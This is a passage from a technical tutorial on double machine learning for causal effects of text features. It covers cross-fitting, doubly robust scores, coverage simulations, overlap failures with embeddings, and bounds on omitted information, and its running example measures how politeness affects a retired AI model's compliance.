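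Chernozhukov and colleagues also give a valid score that uses g, (D − m(W)) · [Y − g(W) − θD]. It subtracts the effect of D itself instead of the effect of its residual, and it is orthogonal in both m and g. In practice ℓ is easier to estimate, because an ordinary prediction of Y from W is enough, while estimating g requires separating it from θD first.

### The doubly robust score for a yes-or-no concept

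The partially linear model assumes that politeness has the same effect for every kind of request. If the effect varies, and C is 1 for a polite request and 0 for a plain one, the residual regression estimates a weighted average of the effects. Karim shows that the weight at each W is e(W)(1 − e(W)), where e(W) is the probability that a request with controls W is polite. Suppose half the requests are about homework and half are about medication. Half of the homework requests are polite, and politeness adds 2 percentage points. A tenth of the medication requests are polite, and politeness adds 10 points. The average effect is 6 points, but the residual regression estimates about 4.1, because politeness varies more among the homework requests.

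The doubly robust score targets the plain average τ. Let Q₁(W) be the average compliance of polite requests with controls W, and Q₀(W) that of plain ones. The score is

ψ = Q₁(W) − Q₀(W) + C(Y − Q₁(W))/e(W) − (1 − C)(Y − Q₀(W))/(1 − e(W)) − τ.

Q₁ − Q₀ is the effect the outcome models predict. The two fractions correct it using the models' errors on actual requests. If only one in five requests of some kind is polite, the error on each polite one counts five times, so it also stands for the four that were not polite. The factor C/e(W) − (1 − C)/(1 − e(W)) is the balancing weight, also called the Riesz representer. Setting the average of ψ to zero gives a direct formula for τ̂, because τ appears only in the last term.

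If the outcome functions are right, the errors Y − Q average zero and it doesn't matter that the weights are wrong. If the probabilities e are right, the weighted errors remove the mistakes in Q. The estimate therefore approaches the true τ if either part is correct, which is why statisticians call the score doubly robust. Karim gives the exact bias that remains when both are estimated from separate data:

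E[ (ê − e) · ( (Q̂₁ − Q₁)/ê + (Q̂₀ − Q₀)/(1 − ê) ) ].

Each term is a product of an error in the probability and an error in an outcome function.

Double robustness alone does not make the interval valid. If more data does not reduce the error in the estimated outcome functions, the bias shrinks only as fast as the error in ê, which is usually slower than the standard error shrinks. Coverage can then get worse as the sample grows, even if the bias approaches zero.

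Overlap matters because small denominators produce large weights. Among requests that are almost always polite, the few plain ones receive very large weights. Researchers often limit ê to a range such as 0.025 to 0.975, which caps any single weight at 40. Even then, the general upper bound on the bias is 40 times the product of the errors. Limiting ê can also introduce bias if the true probabilities lie outside the range.

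### Cross-fitting, step by step

Cross-fitting removes the overfitting bias, which comes from a term in the estimation error that averages V(ĝ(W) − g(W)) over the requests. Similar terms arise for the other nuisance functions. If ĝ is trained on a request, that request's V can be correlated with the error in ĝ. Cross-fitting avoids this by training the ĝ used for each request on other requests. The error in ĝ is then a fixed function of W for that request, and V averages zero at each W. The term therefore has mean zero, and it becomes negligible compared with the standard error as ĝ improves.

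For the partially linear model the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the n requests at random into K folds, commonly five. Requests that are not independent, such as those from one conversation, belong in the same fold.
2. Set fold 1 aside. Train a model that predicts Y from W and a model that predicts D from W on the other folds. Any tuning or model selection has to use those folds only.
3. Use the two models to predict Y and D for the requests in fold 1, and record the residuals Ỹ = Y − ℓ̂(W) and D̃ = D − m̂(W).
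4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds, so that every request has residuals from models that did not see it.
5. Compute θ̂ = Σ D̃Ỹ / Σ D̃² over all n requests.
6. Compute each request's score ψ̂ = D̃(Ỹ − θ̂D̃), and then

   J = (1/n) Σ D̃², σ̂² = (1/n) Σ ψ̂² / J², standard error = σ̂/√n.

7. Report θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors as the 95% interval.

With the doubly robust score, steps 2 and 3 produce ê, Q̂₁ and Q̂₀. The estimate is the average of the score without its −τ term, and J is 1.

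Errors in ℓ̂ and m̂ affect the estimate only through products of these errors. If those products are small enough, the estimate varies between studies almost as it would with the true functions, so the variance formula has no term for training ℓ̂ and m̂. However, the formula treats D as given, so it leaves out the error in a learned concept direction that defines D.

Splitting the data once into a training half and an estimation half would also prevent overfitting bias, but the estimate would use only half the data. Rotating the folds lets every request contribute to the estimate, which makes it more precise. *DoubleML* (2021), which describes an R package for the method, illustrates this gain with simulated estimates.

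Some software defaults omit part of the full procedure. One R package that Karim and Fu examined holds data out for the outcome model but, by default, fits the probability model on the full sample. Many learners also use cross-validation internally to choose their settings, but Karim and Fu stress that this does not make the final estimate cross-fitted.

The estimate also depends on how the data are randomly divided into folds. When Karim repeated the division 100 times on the heart-catheter data, the estimated increase in mortality ranged from 3.8 to 4.7 percentage points, with a median of 4.3. An analyst could keep trying random seeds until the result looked better. Choosing the number of repetitions in advance and sticking to it prevents this. The final estimate is usually θ̃, the median of the estimates θ̂ from each repetition. To estimate its variance, analysts add (θ̂ − θ̃)² to the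 squared standard error from each repetition, then take the median of these sums.

### How accurate the nuisance functions have to be

Orthogonality leaves a bias that depends on products of errors, and this bias has to be small compared with the standard error. Write ‖m̂ − m‖ for the root-mean-square error of m̂ over the population of requests, and likewise for ℓ̂. The main condition is that

‖m̂ − m‖ · ‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖ is small compared with 1/√n.

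The residual-on-residual score also requires θ‖m̂ − m‖² to be small, because the derivation contains the term θE[b²]. For the doubly robust score, the condition applies to the error in ê multiplied by the errors in Q̂₁ and Q̂₀. These conditions hold if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). This is a much weaker requirement than for a plugged-in function, whose error would have to shrink faster than 1/√n.

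Suppose n = 10,000 and the score, divided by J, has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Suppose also that the bias is at most the product of the two errors. The table gives coverage in the worst case, where the two errors are perfectly aligned.

| Error in one function | Error in the other | Largest bias | In standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
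| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.1, with a score that is not orthogonal | – | 0.1 | 10 | 0% |

Errors of 0.1 equal n^(−1/4) at this sample size, so the second row is a borderline case. Halving both errors brings coverage almost back to 95%. An error of 0.1 would make the interval useless if it entered at first order.

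The worst case is often too pessimistic. If the errors in the two functions have a correlation of 0.3 across requests, two errors of 0.1 give a bias of 0.3 standard errors and coverage of about 94%. But the errors may well be strongly correlated, because learners tend to miss the same features of W in both functions. For example, both politeness and compliance are hard to predict for an unusual topic with few examples.

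More data improve coverage only if the learners' estimates of the nuisance functions improve fast enough. Suppose both errors stay at 0.05 while the log grows from 10,000 requests to 160,000. The standard error falls to 0.0025, so the largest bias equals one standard error, and worst-case coverage falls from 94% to 83%.

Researchers cannot check the condition directly, because it concerns the difference between ℓ̂ and the unknown ℓ. A held-out test instead measures the difference between Y and ℓ̂(W), which includes the noise in Y. Held-out error shows which of two learners is closer to ℓ, but not whether that learner is close enough. Comparing the estimates from several good learners gives some further evidence. Ahrens and colleagues did this for a study of an online labour market in which the controls included the text of job postings, and found that reasonable choices of learner led to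 substantially different estimates. Agreement would have been reassuring but not conclusive, since several learners can share a bias.

### Coverage in simulations

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true effect and can count how often the intervals contain it. *Machine learning for causal inference* (Zivich and Breskin, 2020) simulated a study of whether statins, a type of cholesterol drug, prevent cardiovascular disease. The simulation drew 2,000 samples of 3,000 people. Age, cholesterol, diabetes and a risk score affected both treatment and disease, through functions with curves and sudden jumps. An ensemble that combined regression models, a random forest and a small neural network estimated the nuisance functions.

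The study compared two doubly robust estimators. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) uses the doubly robust score given above. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) adjusts the outcome predictions until the weighted errors average zero. The cross-fitted versions trained the two nuisance models on separate thirds of the data and took medians over 100 random divisions. With cross-fitting, the 95% intervals covered the true effect 95.6% of the time for AIPW and 95.0% for TMLE, compared with 91.1% and 89.5% without it.

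Some of this improvement may come from the median rule, which also widens the intervals. Karim and Fu adapted the same simulated study and used a single random forest for the nuisance functions. For the AIPW estimator that trains its two models on separate thirds of the data, coverage rose from 91% with one division to 99% with 25.

The main comparison used 2,500 datasets of 3,000 people each, with one division per dataset. AIPW's confidence intervals covered the true effect 48% of the time without cross-fitting and 94% with five-fold cross-fitting. Cross-fitting only the outcome model lowered TMLE's coverage from 38% to 12%. Cross-fitting both models raised it to 99.9%, because the reported standard errors were more than twice as large as they should have been. AIPW's 94% was also partly luck, since standard errors that were 22% too large made up for a bias of −0.029 in the estimates, against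 a true effect of −0.108.

Larger samples do not remove overfitting bias. In the simulations in *Cross-Fitted Survey-Weighted TMLE with Design-Based Variance for Causal Machine Learning* (2026), coverage without cross-fitting got worse as the number of sampled clusters grew, while coverage with cross-fitting stayed close to 95%.

Cross-fitted intervals can still fail when the learners are not accurate enough. Xu and colleagues simulated data from partially linear models and analysed them with five-fold cross-fitting, repeated ten times. They used 500 datasets per setting, or 300 in the setting with many irrelevant controls. The table shows the coverage of their standard 95% intervals for some of the learners. LightGBM combines many small decision trees.

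| How the data arise | Learner | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear nuisance functions | Least squares | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| | Random forest | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| | LightGBM | 61.6% | 53.8% |
| Nonlinear nuisance functions | Least squares | 2.6% | 0% |
| | Random forest | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| | LightGBM | 93.8% | 81.4% |
| Nonlinear, with 50 irrelevant controls | Random forest | 0% | 0% |
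| | LightGBM | 92.3% | 19.3% |

The random forest results in the linear setting closely match the arithmetic in the previous section. As the sample tripled, the bias shrank only from −0.043 to −0.035, while the average standard error fell from 0.036 to 0.020. The bias therefore rose from 1.2 standard errors to about 1.75, which implies coverage of about 58%.

Bootstrapping the whole procedure did not help here. The random forest's bootstrap intervals had coverage of 79.4% at the smaller sample size and 52.0% at the larger. A bootstrap captures the variation between samples but doesn't remove the bias.

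Xu and colleagues also raised the effect size θ from 0.6 to 5 in the nonlinear setting. LightGBM's coverage at n = 1,000 fell from 93.8% to 17.2%, and its estimates were too low. The term −θE[b²] may be part of the reason, since its magnitude grows with θ and it pulls a positive estimate towards zero.

The random forest ran with default settings and might have done better with tuning, so these results do not show that forests are bad learners. They also do not show that least squares is safe. The practical lesson is to include simple learners among the candidates and compare the results. Xu and colleagues also applied the method to 2,999 US counties to estimate how obesity rises with rurality, measured on a nine-point scale. Least squares gave a slope of 0.057 (interval 0.006 to 0.107), and a neural network gave 0.358 (0.302 to 0.415). Both used the same data and controls, so at least one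 interval must be badly wrong as a statement about a common slope, and a reader who saw only one would have no way to detect the problem.

Poor overlap also causes undercoverage. Karim and Fu made treatment much easier to predict from the controls, so that about 11% of the estimated treatment probabilities fell outside the range from 0.025 to 0.975. Confidence intervals from AIPW covered the true effect about 91% of the time, and those from the versions of TMLE covered it between 66% and 81% of the time. Cross-fitting made little difference because overfitting was not the main problem.

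### Hidden confounding

All of these simulations give the estimator every variable that affects both treatment and outcome. Real data rarely come with that guarantee. Suppose a hidden variable U, such as the standing of the user's account, also affects compliance:

Y = θD + g(W) + βU + ε.

Let U average zero at each value of W. Even with perfect nuisance functions, the residual regression then estimates

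θ + β · E[UV]/E[V²].

Suppose one unit of standing raises compliance by 0.05, and each unit of politeness beyond what the controls predict goes with 0.4 more units of account standing on average. The regression then estimates 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.06. With the standard error of 0.0046 from the earlier example, a typical interval runs from about 0.051 to 0.069. Such intervals have the right coverage for 0.06, the association that remains after adjustment, but they almost never contain the causal slope of 0.04. The same thing happens if an embedding of the message is used as a control and U is a part of the message that the embedding leaves out.

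Neither orthogonality nor cross-fitting helps here. Orthogonality protects against errors in functions of W, and U is not in W. Karim notes that researchers cannot test the assumption of no unmeasured confounding from the data alone, and Ahrens and colleagues regard DML as useful only once the researcher has defined the target and understands the assumptions that connect it to the data. For the retired model, whether a causal reading is justified depends on what the company knows about how its requests arose: which system messages the model received, whether some users had different permissions, and whether the log records these facts. Adding them to W could move the estimate towards 0.04, while a longer log without them would only narrow the interval around 0.06.

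## Estimating a concept's effect from existing text

The calculations for the retired model assumed that every logged request came with a politeness label and a set of controls. Real logs include neither, so the researcher has to derive both from the same messages, in which politeness is mixed with topic, length and tone. If the controls capture too little of the text, differences in topic remain in the estimate, but if they capture so much that they can be used to identify the polite requests, no polite request has a comparable plain one.

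### From a log to an interval

Whole texts can't serve as the treatment, because almost no exact text occurs twice, as Wibisono and Wang (2026) point out in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*. The researcher therefore studies a feature that many texts share, such as politeness. The procedure for estimating its effect has six steps.

1. Label the concept. People can do this, or a classifier that the researcher has checked against people, or a list of words. Labellers should not see the model's replies, since a refusal may make the request look ruder. A word list gives repeatable labels but narrows the claim to the effect of those words.
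2. Represent the rest of the text. The controls W may be hand-coded topic and length, counts of word categories, or an embedding, along with any recorded facts about the user.
3. Fit the nuisance functions with cross-fitting: the propensity e(W), or probability of politeness, and the expected compliance of polite and plain requests. If the same data also train the representation, that training belongs inside the folds.
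4. Check overlap before looking at the effect. Inspect the estimated propensities and the largest balancing weights, and check that weighting makes the polite and plain requests alike in length and topic.
5. Compute the estimate and its standard error from the doubly robust score, with all requests from one user in the same fold and the same resampling unit.
6. Report the interval together with the labelling rule, the representation, the share of extreme propensities, any requests left out, and the estimates from other reasonable representations.

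The standard error in step 5 doesn't account for labelling errors. If one in ten requests in each labelled group is mislabelled, for reasons unrelated to compliance, an effect of ten points appears as eight.

### Why overlap is the hard condition

Politeness is a property of the text, so the full text determines the label. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, note that the probability of the concept given the whole text is therefore either 0 or 1. Given a detailed embedding of the text, the probability is close to 0 or 1.

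The table shows the intermediate cases for 10,000 requests that all have the same propensity, assuming compliance varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Propensity | Polite requests | Weight on each polite request | Weight on each plain request | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 20 | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 200 | 1.005 | 5.7 |

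The average squared weight is 1/(e(1 − e)), which rises from 4 to 21 to 201, and the standard error grows with its square root. Larger weights also magnify mistakes. Overestimating the propensity by 0.01 lowers a weight of 2 to 1.96, but it lowers a weight of 200 to 67. In the last row, a single mislabeled plain request counts 200 times.

Some concepts really are this rare among comparable texts. With text data, however, the representation can create the problem by itself. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, derive a simple bound. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when it predicts the concept from the representation. For a text with a propensity between α and 1 − α, even the best classifier is wrong with probability at least α. Therefore

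share of texts with propensity in [α, 1 − α] ≤ R/α.

If a classifier mislabels 1% of held-out requests, R is at most about 1%, and no more than about 10% of the requests can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. An embedding that allows 99% accuracy is therefore a poor set of controls.

Moderate propensities don't prove that there is overlap or that the adjustment is adequate. Gui and Veitch's remedy is a representation that keeps only what is needed to adjust for confounding. In practice, the propensity model's only inputs are two numbers per text, the predicted outcomes with and without the concept. Imai and Nakamura (2024) tested this approach on simulated outcomes in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Under strong confounding, the estimated propensities spread over a wide range, yet the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 26% of the time. A likely reason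 is that poor outcome predictions contain too little information about the concept and the confounders. Step 4 therefore includes a comparison of length and topic after weighting.

### Trimming changes the question

Researchers usually drop requests with extreme propensities. In the earlier example, half the requests are about homework and half are about medication, and politeness adds 2 points to compliance for homework requests and 10 points for medication requests. Half of the homework requests are polite, but now only 5% of the medication requests are. Each row of the table gives a correct answer for a different population. The standard errors again assume 10,000 requests and a standard deviation of 0.4.

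| Target population | Effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Requests with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Requests weighted by e(1 − e), known as overlap weights | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Polite requests | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Plain requests | 7.2 | 1.7 |

Trimming removes every medication request and leaves an interval of about −0.2 to 4.2 points. That interval is valid for homework requests but badly wrong for the whole log. A company that wants to know what would happen if its blunt users became polite needs the estimate in the last row, which is the least precise.

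An author who trims should therefore describe the remaining requests in ordinary terms, such as their topics and lengths, because readers can't tell which requests have "propensities between 0.1 and 0.9", and that set changes whenever the embedding changes. Clipping the propensities to that range instead keeps all the requests but can bias the estimate.

Wibisono and Wang define the estimand so that overlap holds. They give each text a score for the feature, restricted to lie between ε and 1 − ε, and compare two reweighted versions of the observed texts, one shifted towards high scores and the other towards low scores. Neither version requires a text unlike those in the data. But this weakens the contrast. With ε = 0.1, even the most polite text belongs to the "polite" version with probability 0.9 and to the plain one with probability 0.1, so the estimand is not the effect of making every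 request polite.

### Removing the concept from the controls

Another option is to keep all the texts and change the controls. Neubrander and colleagues use a method they call masking, in which they remove the words that define the concept before building the representation. They prove that masking preserves overlap if the remaining text carries no further information about the concept, given the true confounders.

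They tested this on simulated documents where the concept's true effect was 0.5. Each document was a mixture of topics, and two of the topics consisted of words that defined the concept. The table gives the doubly robust estimates over 1,000 simulations, with propensities clipped to the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Controls | Documents outside the range before clipping | Bias | Standard deviation of the estimates |
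|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.110 | 0.051 |
| All topics | 99.98% | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Topics fitted after masking | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| All topics after erasure with LEACE | Almost none | 0.110 | 0.051 |

Erasure produced the best-looking propensities but removed none of the bias. LEACE gives every control the same average in the two groups, leaving no difference for a linear regression to adjust for. Confounders are features that differ between the groups, so erasure removes the information needed to adjust for them. For example, if homework requests in a log are more polite than other requests, removing everything that predicts politeness also removes part of the topic. The adjustment of Feldman and colleagues carries the same risk because it also removes concept information from embeddings.

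For embeddings, Neubrander and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on about 13,500 Amazon reviews in which a neutral token replaced each sentiment word. They also penalised estimated propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9. The median share of reviews with estimates inside this range was between 87% and 98% in four simulated settings, compared with 2% to 6% for a method trained on the full text. However, this share is less informative because the penalty pushes estimates into the range whether or not comparable reviews exist.

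Good overlap did not guarantee a valid interval either. With a yes-or-no outcome and strong confounding, the masked estimates had a bias of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.039. A 95% interval based on that standard deviation would contain the true effect only about 27% of the time. In the other three settings, the same calculation gives coverage of 92% to 94%.

Neubrander and colleagues also applied masking to 8,000 complaints about financial companies, to test whether hedging words such as "perhaps" affect the chance of a timely response. The raw difference was −3.3 percentage points. After adjustment it was −0.6, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. They conclude that hedging has no effect, but the interval includes the raw difference. Also, each untimely response was paired with a timely one to a similar complaint, so half the responses were late by design, and the estimate in percentage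 points does not apply to complaints in general.

Masking suits concepts that a word list can define. It is less suited to politeness, because deleting "please" and "could you" from requests would leave greetings, thanks and sentence structure, any of which can still reveal politeness.

### Approximating the language outside the concept

Lin and colleagues leave the text intact and study how detailed the controls should be. Their target is the isolated effect. Since nobody observes the other content q, they replace it with an approximation W. The estimator is

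τ̂ = (1/m) Σⱼ [Q̂₁(Wⱼ) − Q̂₀(Wⱼ)] + (1/n) Σᵢ γ̂ᵢ (Yᵢ − Q̂(Cᵢ, Wᵢ)).

This is the doubly robust estimator with a choice of target population. The first average is over m texts from that population, and the second is over the n texts with observed outcomes. Q̂(C, W) is Q̂₁ or Q̂₀, whichever matches the text's label, and γ̂ is the balancing weight.

When overlap is poor, Lin and colleagues switch to the effect among texts that have the concept. With p as the share of such texts, the weights become

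γ = 1/p for texts with the concept, and γ = −e(W)/[(1 − e(W))p] for the others.

Propensities near zero are no longer a problem, only those near one, because a plain request that resembles no polite one gets a weight near zero. But the estimate no longer covers kinds of requests that are never polite.

The paper computes the nuisance functions with five-fold cross-fitting and bases the interval on the variance of the scores. The variance formula in its appendix gives the variance of a single score, so it has to be divided by the number of texts once more to give the variance of their average.

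The first test used 5,000 Amazon reviews. Each review had ten features from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as "home" and "netspeak" (internet slang). Lin and colleagues simulated the number of "helpful" votes as a linear function of the ten features plus noise, so they knew each feature's true effect. They then treated one feature as the concept and used between two and nine of the others as controls. The estimates generally got closer to the true effects as they added controls, although for several concepts the third, fourth and fifth controls did not improve them.

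Adding controls also increased the weights. In a nonlinear version of the test, the estimate for netspeak began to move away from the true effect after the sixth control, and the average squared weight jumped with the last one. The intervals still contained the true effect. Adding every available control is therefore not safe as a general rule, even when every variable belongs in the outcome model.

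The second test used 5,060 Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The concept was which drug the poster had taken, and the outcome was whether they had lost more than 5% of their starting weight. The reference effect came from a clinical trial. Lin and colleagues compared dictionaries, language-model embeddings, embeddings compressed to 200 dimensions, and answers that GPT-3.5 extracted from each post.

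Every interval contained both the trial's effect and zero, so the data were not enough to confirm an effect or identify the best representation. Compressing two of the embeddings moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it, but the intervals are so wide that the shift could be due to chance. Even if the adjustment is perfect, the effect among Reddit users may differ from the trial's, because the trial enrolled patients with type 2 diabetes.

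The average squared weight was a useful warning. It was far larger for one embedding, MPNet, than for two others with the same number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine overlap. For some representations its estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and points to unreliable weights. Lin and colleagues combine this measure with the outcome model's error to bound the bias from omitted language. Each of their intervals comes from a single dataset, so they did not measure coverage.

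### Learning the controls from a language model's activations

Imai and Nakamura take the representation of each text from the model that produces it. A language model writes biographies of politicians, and survey respondents rate randomly assigned biographies from 0 to 100. The researchers run the model themselves, so they can save its activations R as it generates each biography. For texts that already exist, they ask the model to repeat each one word for word and save the activations from that run. With Llama 3 8B, they use the last layer's activations at the last token, which gives 4,096 numbers per text.

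Four assumptions carry most of the argument:

- Random assignment: which text a respondent reads has nothing to do with how that person tends to rate.
- A label fixed by the text: the text alone determines whether the concept T is present. An extension covers readers who perceive it differently.
- Deterministic generation: the same activations always produce the same text, so R contains everything in the text that could affect the rating.
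- Separability: the rating depends on T and on other features U, the other features do not determine T, and changing T does not force U to change.

The paper's small examples illustrate separability. If T is the gender of a pronoun and U is whether the sentence mentions a lawyer or doctor, an editor can change "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" without changing U. If T is the honorific "Mr." and U is the presence of male pronouns, changing "Mrs. Park" to "Mr. Park" in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", which changes U. Politeness and length may also be inseparable, since most polite versions of a request are longer.

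R determines T, so R itself cannot serve as the controls. Imai and Nakamura instead learn a function f(R), called a deconfounder, that satisfies

E[Y | T, f(R)] = E[Y | T, R].

Once T and f(R) are known, the rest of the activation does not help predict the average rating. A neural network learns f. Its shared layer turns the 4,096 numbers into 2,048, and two branches predict the rating from those 2,048, one trained on texts with the concept and the other on texts without it. Training minimises only the error in the predicted rating. Each branch is trained on a single value of T, so encoding T in the shared layer would not reduce this error. A separate model then predicts T from f(R) to obtain the propensity.

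For cross-fitting, they split the training folds again, using one part to train the deconfounder and the outcome branches and the other to train the propensity model. They then use the models from both parts to compute the doubly robust score on the held-out fold.

This training can leave information about T in the 2,048 numbers, so the researcher still has to inspect the propensities. Neubrander and colleagues also disagree with training on the outcome alone, arguing that a representation that isn't also trained to predict the concept may miss features that matter for the adjustment. On their Amazon data, a method that wasn't trained to predict the concept gave an estimate close to the unadjusted difference. Imai and Nakamura object that training on both the outcome and the concept drives the propensities to 0 or 1. Neubrander and colleagues avoid the worst of this by masking the words that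 define the concept, but this requires a list of those words. Which approach is better probably depends on how strongly the confounders affect the outcome and on whether such a list exists.

To measure coverage, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 write 4,000 biographies. The concept was a military background, defined by the words "military", "veteran" or "army". The hidden confounders were a topic and a sentiment score, and the true effect was between 10 and 20 points on the simulated outcome. In a second scenario, the concept and the confounder were two topics that share many words, which probably violates separability. The table gives results from 200 simulations per setting, and the last column is for Imai and Nakamura's implementation of Gui and Veitch's method.

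| Separability | Confounding | Coverage | Average interval width | Coverage of the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Weak | 94% | 3.5 | 93% |
| Plausible | Moderate | 95% | 9.0 | 92% |
| Plausible | Strong | 88% | 113 | 26% |
| Probably violated | Weak | 0% | 1.5 | 5% |
| Probably violated | Moderate | 0% | 2.9 | 6% |
| Probably violated | Strong | 0% | 29.8 | 26% |

With 1,000 simulations and plausible separability, coverage was 89% to 93%, and it was 90% to 93% when the model repeated existing texts. These rates are slightly too low but far better than the 0% coverage without adjustment. Under strong confounding, the intervals were several times as wide as the effect, so they were of little practical use despite near-correct coverage.

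Violating separability made the intervals narrower as well as wrong, so the problem could not be detected from their width. With weak confounding, the adjusted estimate was more biased than the raw difference (3.2 versus 2.2). The problem was visible in the propensities, which were close to zero for texts without the concept.

These simulations reused one set of biographies and redrew only the noise in the ratings, so the coverage figures leave out the variation from drawing new biographies. That variation matters for any claim about military backgrounds in general.

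Imai and Nakamura then analysed 5,291 real ratings of 1,246 biographies from an earlier experiment. They estimated that a military background raises the rating by 4.9 points (interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 (−4.3 to −4.2) and 45.7 (33.7 to 57.7). With those methods, every propensity score was below 0.01 or above 0.99, which is enough reason to reject both intervals.

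The 4.9-point estimate is more believable, but its interval is probably too narrow. The analysis treats the ratings as independent, although each respondent rated up to four biographies and each biography received about four ratings. Only 362 ratings concerned a candidate with a military background, which suggests roughly 85 different biographies. To support a claim about such biographies in general, the analysis should resample by biography.

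The method only partly applies to the retired model's log. The company could pass the logged requests through an open model and learn a deconfounder from its activations. But users chose how to write their requests, and nobody randomly assigned them to accounts and system messages, so the company would still need separate controls for the resulting differences between requests.

### When the concept and the controls are in different texts

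Overlap is less likely to fail when the treatment is not part of the text used as controls. Early work on DML with language models studied this easier case. *DoubleLingo* (Veljanovski and Wood-Doughty, 2024) gives the example of estimating the effect of antibiotics on disease progression, with a patient's clinical notes as controls. The notes may help predict whether the patient was prescribed antibiotics, but they don't necessarily determine it.

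They used language models for both nuisance functions and compared the estimates with a known effect in 100 datasets. The average relative error was 10.3%, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier method and 21.4% without adjustment. The errors varied so much between datasets that the gap between the first two figures is weak evidence of an improvement. The results are for point estimates, without confidence intervals.

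Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, use DML to estimate the effects of prompts. A prompt is a reusable instruction, and a query is the problem the model has to solve. A prompt can look good in past records because people used it on easy queries. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the main dimensions of the prompt's embedding as the treatment and the query's embedding as the controls. They use the estimated effects to choose a prompt for each new query.

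They judge the estimates by how well they rank prompts on unseen queries and by the accuracy of the prompts that the search finds. The causal estimates beat ordinary predictions on both measures. But a good ranking does not show that an interval is accurate, because an error that shifts every prompt's estimated effect by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Testing intervals against known effects

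Researchers can measure coverage by simulating outcomes on real texts, but they have to decide which features of the text act as confounders. Neubrander and colleagues extracted the confounders from the masked reviews, which guarantees that masking preserves them. With real outcomes, however, a word such as "loved" might define the sentiment and also carry information needed for the adjustment.

The benchmark used in *DoubleLingo* takes real outcomes from a randomised trial. Its creators discard cases according to a rule that depends on the treatment and on the topic of the accompanying text. This creates confounding, but the full trial still provides the reference effect. The 100 datasets all come from the same trial, so they vary less than 100 separate studies would.

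People can also write the counterfactual texts. For CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, they edited reviews to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. Running a model on both versions gives a direct estimate of its response to that aspect, which researchers can compare with estimates that use only the original reviews. The direct estimate also has sampling error, because it averages over a finite number of pairs. If the two estimates are independent and have the same standard error, a valid 95% interval around the estimate from the original reviews will contain the direct estimate only about 83% of the time. A rate below 95% on such a benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a method's intervals are invalid.

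Researchers can run a similar check on their own data. Imai and Nakamura suggest having a person or a language model change only the concept in each text, collecting new outcomes for the edited texts, and comparing the resulting estimate with the original one. This works for human readers and for models that are still running. The company could not run the check on the retired model, only on a successor, and agreement between the estimates would be indirect evidence about the original model.

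## What an embedding leaves out and how to bound the error

Suppose the company masks the polite words in its log and uses an embedding of the rest of each request as the controls. DML then compares polite requests with plain requests that have similar embeddings. If the embedding does not fully separate homework requests from medication requests, the comparison still mixes the two topics.

*Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the gap between such a comparison's estimate and the effect the researcher wants. The gap depends on information that the embedding discarded, so researchers usually can't calculate it, but they can use the formula to bound it.

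### The omitted-information identity

Let D be 1 for a polite request and 0 for a plain one. (This was C earlier, but C has another meaning in the bound below.) Let Z be everything else that a fair comparison must hold equal, and let X be the embedding, which contains only part of the information in Z. The expected compliance and the balancing weight are g\*(D, Z) and α\*(D, Z) with full information, and g_X(D, X) and α_X(D, X) with the embedding.

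A balancing weight turns an average of outcomes into an effect, so

θ\* = E[g\*α\*] and θ_X = E[g_X α_X].

Here θ\* is the full-information effect and θ_X is the representation-specific target, the quantity that the estimator reaches when the embedding stands in for the full content. To compare them, write g\* as g_X + Δg and α\* as α_X + Δα, and multiply out:

θ\* = θ_X + E[g_X Δα] + E[α_X Δg] + E[Δg Δα].

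Among requests with the same D and X, g_X is the average of g\*, so Δg averages zero. All those requests have the same α_X, which makes E[α_X Δg] zero. The same argument removes E[g_X Δα], because α_X is the average of α\* among those requests. This leaves

θ\* − θ_X = E[(g\* − g_X)(α\* − α_X)].

For example, suppose half the requests are about homework and half about medication, and politeness adds 4 percentage points to compliance for both. Users are polite in 80% of the homework requests and 20% of the medication requests. The model complies with 90% of plain homework requests and 80% of plain medication requests. If the embedding omits the topic entirely, the researcher compares 92% average compliance among polite requests with 82% among plain ones and estimates an effect of 10 points instead of 4, an error of exactly the size the identity gives.

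| Requests | Share of the log | g\* − g_X | α\* − α_X | Contribution to θ\* − θ_X (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, homework | 40% | 0.02 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| Polite, medication | 10% | −0.08 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Plain, homework | 10% | 0.08 | −3 | −2.4 |
| Plain, medication | 40% | −0.02 | 0.75 | −0.6 |

### Why predicting the outcome well is not enough

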